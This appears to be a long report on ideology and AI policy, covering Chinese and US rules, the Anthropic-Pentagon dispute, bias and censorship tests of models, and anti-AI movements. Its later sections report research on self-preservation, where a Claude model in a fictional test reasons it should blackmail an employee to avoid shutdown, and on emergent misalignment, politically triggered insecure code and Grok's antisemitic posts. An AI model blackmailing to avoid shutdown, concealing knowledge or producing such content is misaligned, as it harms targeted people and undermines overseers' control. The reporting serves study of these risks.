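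The race model by Armstrong and colleagues offers another way to test Aschenbrenner's idea. In the version where everyone knows all capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. A country with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it doubles its lead while enmity stays the same, its safety level rises to 0.8. But if it wins public support for the effort by portraying the rival as a mortal enemy, and enmity also doubles to 1, its safety level stays at 0.4. In this model, a larger lead therefore improves safety only if the politics of gaining it raises enmity by a smaller proportion than the lead.

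### China's rule on socialist values

In July 2023 China issued rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The rules require these systems to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. The list is vague, but the rules also ban specific kinds of content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The rules' stated aims are to encourage the healthy development of the technology and protect national security and the public interest.

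The state checks much of this before a product reaches the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard specifies the tests. Developers need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a model that avoided politics altogether would fail.

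Abiri compared the final rules with an earlier draft and found that the government had dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand that all output be true and accurate, but had kept the requirement on socialist values. The rules apply only to services offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can develop a model for research, and a company can use one internally, without meeting them. Similar compartmentalization protected physics under Stalin and, for a time, Heisenberg in Nazi Germany. The Chinese Communist Party, with about 100 million members and an official doctrine, is the clearest case of a mass ideological movement governing a leading AI power. It has imposed its doctrine on chatbot output for the public but has mostly avoided letting that doctrine slow the technology down.

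### The American order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It argues that people will increasingly learn about the world from AI, so political agendas must not distort AI's answers. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. Federal agencies may buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

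The order works through contracts. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the government can cancel the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A supplier can show that it complies by, for example, disclosing the standing instructions it gives its model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers.

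Each government wrote its rules with a particular ideological enemy in mind. The American order calls for neutrality, but the only ideology it singles out is "diversity, equity and inclusion", which it describes as destructive. Officials who decide what counts as neutral may overlook slant in the other direction. Both governments also leave room for the uses that matter most for national power.

The differences are larger. The Chinese rules apply to every AI service offered to the public and require support for the ruling party's values, whereas an American company can ignore the order by giving up federal customers. Americans can also criticize the order, challenge it in court and vote for a president who would repeal it. The order could still have considerable indirect effects, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The Chinese rules are clearly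 a case of ideological capture, though a limited one. The American order could become a tool for capture if officials enforced it selectively, but its text alone is not ideological capture.

Neither rule seems likely to slow AI much, but they may make its development less careful. Developers who train a model to conceal part of what it has learned may find it harder to tell whether it is concealing something else. Political control also makes a model more useful for propaganda, even if its engineers have made it follow instructions well.

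### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed what the military could do with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon had been using Claude in military operations since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th.

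The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Congress wrote the laws behind this label mainly to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. But Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months. In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the law firm Wiley found this hard to reconcile with the ban.

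The government argued that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might limit lawful operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology controlling how the military lawfully uses it. Judges who leaned towards the government also raised concerns about AI itself. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This problem is real, but it applies to every advanced model, including those the Pentagon kept buying.

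Anthropic replied that it had openly negotiated over contract terms and that the government was punishing it for its views. Anthropic (2026) explained in its court brief that the government had made two designations under separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

Two courts disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk, and held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job.

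A military conflict far short of total war also gave judges a reason to defer to the government. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

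On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

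The dispute does not fit the definition of ideological capture well. Nobody ordered Claude to reach particular conclusions, and a government with no ideology might also resent a supplier that sets limits on its weapons. The dispute was certainly political in part, since Trump's post attacked Anthropic as left-wing and woke. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the language on lawful use but said the agreement also set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the two companies' limits were equivalent, the Pentagon was objecting to Anthropic rather than to its terms. But OpenAI had accepted wording that Anthropic rejected, and the difference may have mattered to both sides.

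The government's action is probably best described as coercion, because it used security powers to make Anthropic give up control over how the government could use the company's product. In ordinary procurement, a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and few people dispute that the Pentagon could have done so. Notice & Comment, a blog run by the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that the department instead used a rarely invoked security law. Hegseth's announcement went further by covering contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had nothing to do with the military.

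This matters for AI risk mainly because it affects who can refuse a government's demands. A model's refusals and a developer's contract terms offer protection only if the government cannot override them. One can reasonably argue that an elected government, not a company, should decide how a country defends itself, but that argument is weaker where the law has not kept up with the technology. Most surveillance laws were written when watching everyone required an enormous staff, so a lawful programme could now go far beyond what legislators imagined.

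### Signs of restraint

A ruling party has reason to fear AI that obeys nobody, so nationalist governments have their own motive for keeping AI under control. Xi Jinping called for mastery of advanced chips at a 2025 meeting, where he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. But "controllable" can mean that a system won't escape human control or that it won't contradict the party, and Chinese officials seem to want both. Only the first kind of control would reduce the risk of an accident that affects other countries.

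In the United States, Trump's public statements on AI changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). He also wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six AI companies, and in early October he set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

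A leader with loyal followers can change course without losing much support, and Trump moved from "hoax" to a safety accord in fifteen days. Ordinary political pressure may explain the shift equally well, since concern about AI was rising and voters were turning against new data centres. Throughout, he said that any limit on AI had to leave America ahead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an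 independent board committee meet to review compliance.

These steps are modest because the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the accord as an alternative to regulation, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Even without legal force, an outside auditor who finds a serious problem creates a record that a company cannot easily ignore. The accord's terms are also the same for several competitors, so none of them loses ground to the others by complying. It does not address foreign competitors, which are the harder part of the problem.

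Congress was considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), also from Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which had become law by early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI improves. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

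### Telling belief from competition

Competition between states explains only part of American AI policy. Biden and Trump both wanted the United States to lead, and both treated China as the main competitor, but they disagreed about safety rules and chip exports. Since the rival was the same, competition alone doesn't explain this disagreement. It also came from different beliefs about how soon AGI would arrive and what it would do, and from pressure by companies such as Nvidia. People can hold such beliefs about technology without any nationalist or millenarian doctrine.

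A better test of whether ideology drives a government is whether it will accept weaker AI to uphold its doctrine. A government that cares only about winning should drop any doctrine that weakens its AI. China has enforced its doctrine where doing so reduced capability only a little, and relaxed other rules where they would have reduced it more, so its conduct is consistent with either motive. A clearer sign of ideology would be a purge of leading engineers for disloyalty, or a demand that military models follow party teaching even when this made them less accurate.

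The treatment of Anthropic is harder to explain by competition with China. The US government was trying to stay ahead of China, yet it cut its own agencies off from one of the strongest American models and tried to cut Anthropic off from a large part of its market. Officials could answer that an army needs reliable suppliers more than it needs the best model, which is a competitive reason. It would help to know whether the Pentagon would have treated a politically friendly company the same way for refusing the same wording.

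The most informative test would be an offer of mutual limits with inspections. A government driven by fear of its rival should be interested, because the offer would address that fear. A government whose followers regard any limit as submission to an enemy would probably refuse, even if the inspections were good. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had to make that choice. Transformer mentions a report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led on the American side by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, which leaves little room for one the two countries write together.

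## Tests of ideology in AI models

China requires chatbots to uphold socialist values, and the American government wants to buy only models without a partisan slant. Researchers have tested how models answer political questions, and whether training a model to give approved answers makes it less safe in other ways.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from countries including the United States, China, Russia and France in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). Small differences in wording can change a model's answer to a direct political question, so they instead asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from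 very negative to very positive.

Language and region both affected the models' answers. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while the model from Elon Musk's xAI favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's, perhaps because Alibaba wants foreign customers. Both companies work under the same government, so its doctrine alone cannot explain the difference.

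The models graded their own descriptions, and a slanted model might rate a slanted text as neutral. The study also did not identify what caused the differences. A slant can come from a model's training text, from later training that rewards some answers over others, or from instructions that a company adds to every conversation.

### State media in the training data

Governments can influence models they do not regulate by filling the web with their own text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web pages of the kind developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the collection) closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share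 of matching documents reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of this text.

The team tested the effect of such text by training Meta's Llama 2 further on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's in almost 80% of comparisons. Ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democracy.

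American commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, commercial models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government in its country's own language where the press was less free. This last result is only a correlation, and companies keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional.

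State-produced text probably influences models most in languages with little other writing online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Developers can filter out such material, but someone has to decide what counts as propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering out Russian state propaganda.

### Censorship in Chinese models

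Chinese developers also restrict their models deliberately. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how often 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving criticisms of China found in mainstream Western news and human rights reports. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests involving ordinary claims and 18% of those involving criticisms of China. The gap was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Compliance dropped by less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when requests involved criticisms of China (83%) than when they involved ordinary claims (70%).

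Some of this censorship happens outside the model. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts. For an older model, DeepSeek-R1, the evidence on whether censorship happens outside the model is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of mostly Western models, while its answers on American politics did not. A copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not differ from those models on the Chinese topics. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers, which a filter around the original model could not explain.

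Small tests can badly exaggerate these effects. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a gap of 88 percentage points between Kimi K2's handling of Chinese political topics and other topics on eight questions, but the gap fell to 9 points with 32 questions. Counting refusals can also miss a slant altogether. Alibaba's Qwen answered the questions it was asked, but human reviewers found Communist Party propaganda in 94% of its Chinese-language answers.

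### Grok in July 2025

A company can change the political views a chatbot expresses within days by rewriting its instructions. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them well. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day and paused the bot's replies.

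xAI apologized for Grok's antisemitic posts and blamed a code update that it called "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that these instructions encouraged politically incorrect statements and led Grok to copy the tone of other people's posts, even extremist ones.

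Musk gave a different explanation. In a post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through instructions, but that "too much garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Both accounts could be true if the instructions brought out something Grok had already learned. The software developer Willison (2025) noted a later fix that instructed Grok to form its own analysis instead of following the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

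xAI's chatbot praised Hitler, which nobody at the company seems to have intended. The company wanted a bolder chatbot and evidently did not test the change well enough. A government that ordered a quick political change to a widely used model could make the same mistake, with worse results if the model were running software or weapons instead of posting on X.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

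*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks, varying an irrelevant phrase about who the code was for. Without such a phrase, R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time. The rate was 27.2% when R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

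CrowdStrike described the increase for Tibet as almost 50%, but it was 43%. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each phrase, so the increase was about 20 insecure programs. It called several of its results statistically significant, but it tested 121 combinations of phrases, and a few would probably appear significant by chance. An AI judge graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 answers that a person also graded. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection against security flaws, and its report ends by inviting readers to try its products.

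*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes how the researcher gersonkroiz and a colleague tried four ways to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed. They tried two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases on 20 tasks, changed how the judge graded the code, measured ordinary programming ability, and used a separate set of 282 security tests. They saw no noticeable difference with any of these approaches. On one set of problems, R1 started refusing only when they linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

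This failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The first approach produced only 100 answers per phrase, so it had about a 30% chance of detecting a real rise from 19% to 27%. The judge also rated about 85% of R1's code insecure even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for that rate to rise. gersonkroiz adds that neither researcher had a security background and that CrowdStrike had left out details they needed.

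*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), a larger test of irrelevant wording, found that phrases about industries such as banking and nuclear power had no significant effect on the security of code from six models. This makes it less likely that models are generally sensitive to irrelevant context, but none of the phrases were political, so CrowdStrike's finding remains unconfirmed. A larger independent test with published tasks could settle the question fairly cheaply.

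CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for disfavoured groups. It suggested that training on party values had given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which then affected unrelated work, but said it did not have enough information to tell.

### How narrow training spreads

The proposed explanation draws on a better-established effect called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure. The models' answers on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The online post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offers a milder interpretation, that the training mostly removes restraints.

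Training a model on politically slanted answers about one subject can similarly shift its answers on others, even when the training examples look harmless. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics, written in dry academic prose with a right-leaning or left-leaning emphasis. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's safety screening. The model trained on right-leaning answers moved right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the one trained on left-leaning answers moved left.

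Some answers to leading questions became extreme. On a scale from 0 to 1, the left-leaning model scored 0.37 for extreme left-wing content, compared with 0.11 for the original GPT-4.1. The right-leaning model scored 0.28 for extreme right-wing content, up from 0.09. But it also scored 0.31 for extreme left-wing content, which suggests that the training weakened its general restraints on extreme content as well as changing its politics. A government that trained a model on a moderate version of its doctrine might therefore get a more extreme model than it wanted.

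Training can also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's older Claude models in fictional situations where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

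A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. It also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour, although the examples looked nothing like the tests. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

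Ideological training that only rewards approved answers resembles the approach that worked worst. A regime could instead use the better method, teaching a model the reasons behind its doctrine. If that worked, the model might apply the doctrine consistently in situations its makers had never considered, which would make it more useful to a fanatical owner. Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

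The blackmail test is also a small example of how a patriotic goal can go wrong. The fictional company told the model to serve American interests and then planned to replace it. In one answer, the model reasoned that it could not serve those interests if the company shut it down, so it should use an employee's affair as leverage. A model with another strong goal might reason the same way.

### What doctrine costs a model

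Lysenko's victory deprived the Soviet Union of much of its expertise in genetics, but censoring an AI model can leave its knowledge in place. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked two Qwen models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often gave false answers but sometimes true ones. They gave more true answers when the researchers first showed them truthful answers to other questions, had them continue a piece of text instead of replying in a chat, or trained them to be honest on unrelated subjects.

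The researchers also asked a censored model to check its own answers for falsehoods, and it did this almost as well as an uncensored model. Similarly, CrowdStrike found that R1 sometimes drew up a detailed plan for a Falun Gong request in its written reasoning, including pieces of code, and then refused in its final answer.

A model like this resembles a Soviet biologist who recited Lysenko's doctrine in public but still understood genetics. A government could give the public the censored version and keep a franker one for its own planners, so it might lose little power by imposing the doctrine. But Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which makes surviving knowledge easier to find, and none of their methods removed every falsehood. If a state kept the facts out of the training data, the model would have no knowledge of them to recover.

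False doctrine can also damage a model's judgement beyond its original subject. After Graham and colleagues trained one model on pseudoscientific answers about food safety, its tendency to challenge users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their political training changed scores on a school mathematics test by no more than one percentage point, but such a test is a weak measure of what a government would want from its best AI.

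A direct test would be to train two copies of the same advanced model, one with a political doctrine and one without. Researchers could then compare their forecasts, military plans and research, and check whether either was more likely to deceive its operators or resist shutdown. None of these studies made that comparison, so it is unknown how much doctrine weakens a model's most valuable abilities or how it affects the risk of losing control.

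## Popular movements for and against AI

Many people who build AI fear it but keep going because their competitors would not stop, and governments hesitate to restrain them for much the same reason. Voters and protesters are not competing in this race, so they can demand a halt without falling behind. If they win, every company in the country has to slow down at once. A popular movement may therefore be the only force able to slow AI in peacetime. Unlike Stalin and Hitler, who damaged their countries' science unintentionally, such a movement would slow AI on purpose. Its effect depends on what its members want, because companies can satisfy many opponents of AI without slowing it or making it safer.

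### Data centres on the ballot

The most successful opposition to AI so far has been to data centres, the large halls of computers where companies train and run AI models. They use a great deal of electricity and often water. In April 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local votes on them. On 3 November there were 41 in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives 45, and *American Voters Overwhelmingly Reject AI Data Centers* (Gault, 2026) gives more than 40 in 13 states. In all three counts, the industry lost almost everywhere.

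Six cities banned data centres outright and 12 capped the centres' electricity use, Gault reports. Small towns have also adopted bans, according to the Maine Monitor's *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, had already passed a permanent ban in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, Fox Business reports in *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

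*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters sided against data centres, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. Mahoney overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, banned or halted construction. The referendum in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% of voters opposed data centres, was only advisory (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

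The industry's one victory was a small one in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 residents. They voted 325 to 105 against a rule requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The rule would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there. According to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the mayor said the vote was not simply a referendum on data centres. A local campaigner told Rogelberg that residents had heard about the project only three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the company two months earlier.

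National politicians have reason to take notice. Miller cites a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry, lost his bid for a fourth term. He may have lost for other reasons, but other candidates will probably still see his defeat as a warning.

The local votes themselves will probably slow AI very little. Texas alone has more than 300 working data centres and plans for about as many more, and a company that loses a vote in one town can try the next. OpenAI has responded to local opposition by rebranding its construction and promising benefits to nearby communities.

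### Walkouts, statements and resignations

Other opponents object to the technology itself. A group called Irreplaceable organized a walkout for 20 October 2026 to demand a freeze on AI. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. In November several hundred people marched with the campaign group PauseAI from the BBC to Downing Street in London, carrying signs, one of which called AI the stupidest way to die, according to Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* ("Hundreds of activists in England demand stricter AI regulation").

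A second London march, planned for 5 December, had quite different aims. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists copyright theft, misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage as grievances, and does not mention extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that AI's opponents include scientists, artists, housing campaigners and schoolchildren.

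The broadest coalition formed around an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 other people also signed. People who agree on little else could sign it partly because it didn't specify how to enforce the ban.

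Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed too. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in 2025 that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That month two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump supporting American leadership in AI but warning against building machines that nobody could control.

Some of the most influential opponents have come from AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, public attention to the danger then surged. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its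 controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Joseph Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos had no such effect, so going public evidently makes a difference. But if all safety-minded staff left the leading companies, as Bengio urged them to in October, the people who worried least would be left building the most dangerous systems.

This is not yet a mass ideological movement. The opponents are numerous and increasingly organized, but they share no doctrine about how society should change.

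### What each motive could change

Families worried that a data center will raise their electricity bills want the company to pay for its own power supply or build elsewhere. Neither would change how dangerous the AI is. Higher costs might slow construction a little, but the richest companies could most easily afford them.

Workers who fear for their jobs might win limits on where employers use AI. Companies could still train powerful models and use them in their own laboratories, so these limits would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. They might do more to prevent a seizure of power. A ruler who needs clerks, police officers and soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders, and this check on power weakens as AI replaces them. Campaigns against surveillance directly address the misuse of AI.

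Religious opponents of AI often object to machines making decisions they think only people should make, such as whether to kill someone. Rules based on that principle could restrict autonomous weapons. Faith also makes people harder to buy off with a new school or cheaper electricity. This firmness could become a problem if the best available agreement allowed some advanced AI under strict inspection and believers saw any compromise as a betrayal.

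Fear of extinction is the only one of these motives that leads directly to limits on training the most capable systems, so the opposition's most ambitious demands come from people worried about extinction. It is also the most abstract motive, so many of the opposition's votes come from people worried about bills and pollution. If companies pay the bills, the coalition could lose most of its voters before it has made AI any safer.

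### What earlier movements achieved

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in children's bones and teeth. Parents and scientists campaigned against the tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned them everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout and protected many people. But the United States went on to explode more bombs underground than it had tested in all the years before it, and the protests faded while the arms race continued.

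The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit for the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis also helped, because it had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev the year before. Both governments also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb.

The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s asked both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It began with local referendums in western Massachusetts in 1980. In 1982, about a million people demonstrated in New York, and freeze proposals won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. The freeze never happened, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, was easily re-elected in 1984. Yet his language towards the Soviet Union softened, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

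Wittner thinks the movement helped bring about that change. In a study of several decades of American policy, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found that protest could push governments into arms control talks. Other scholars give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons, the American military build-up, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over a struggling Soviet economy in 1985. The freeze movement probably did more to start negotiations than to decide how they ended. An AI movement might similarly get Washington to make an offer, but it could not make Beijing accept it.

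Opponents of nuclear power could act more directly, by fighting each plant in court. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. But costs had been rising and demand for electricity slowing before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so many projects would have failed even without protests. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies and found that political institutions strongly affected what the movements achieved. France's centralized government, for example, kept building reactors despite large demonstrations.

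A movement's success could also do harm. After decades of protest, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants and replaced much of their output with coal power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops shows how a movement can win in one region without stopping a technology worldwide. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow very few. Protesters benefited from the "mad cow disease" scandal, which had just destroyed much of the public's trust in official assurances. Supermarkets dropped the products once shoppers disliked them. Farmers in North and South America planted the crops anyway, and Europe imported them as animal feed. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argues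 that European attitudes also discouraged African governments from adopting crops that could have helped poor farmers.

As with these crops, a region can refuse AI while others go ahead. But crops grown in Iowa pose little danger to Europeans who don't eat them, whereas an AI that escapes control in one country could harm people everywhere.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development. Gallup found in 2025 that about 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for this policy, and it is easy to agree that something should be safe first. Support might be lower in a poll that asked people to give up a particular medicine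 or pay higher taxes.

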